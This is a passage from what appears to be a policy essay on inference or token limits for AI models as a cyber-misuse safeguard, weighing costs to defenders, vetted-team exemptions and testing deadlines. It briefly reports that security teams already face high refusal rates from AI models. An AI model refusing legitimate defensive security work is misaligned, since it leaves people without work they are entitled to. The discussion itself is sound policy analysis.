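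Security teams would still be subject to the limit. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them already faced high refusal rates. Kassianik and colleagues found that extra spending helps attackers more than defenders, which suggests that a limit would hurt defenders less than attackers. But the defence tasks in that study involved searching logs after an intrusion. A team that looks for flaws in its own software does much the same work as an attacker, and a limit would hurt it as much.

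Anthropic's newest safeguards let Fable 5.1 find software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. A token limit could make the same distinction, leaving the search for flaws unlimited and restricting long runs that try to turn a flaw into a working attack.

Vetted teams could have a higher inference limit or no limit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the company has set aside $35 million in credits for people who secure open-source software, so it is already paying for some defenders to use more inference. Exemptions also give companies power over who can compete. Axios noted in June that AI companies now help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. An independent researcher without an employer to vouch for her, or a small firm in a country where the provider does little vetting, could wait longest for access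 while facing the same attackers.

Testers need an exemption as well, since they have to run the model above the public ceiling before anyone can raise it. If they are slow, the ceiling stays where it is and legitimate users lose more with each month of delay. A regulator could set a deadline for each new test, but would then have to decide whether the ceiling rises automatically if testers miss it.
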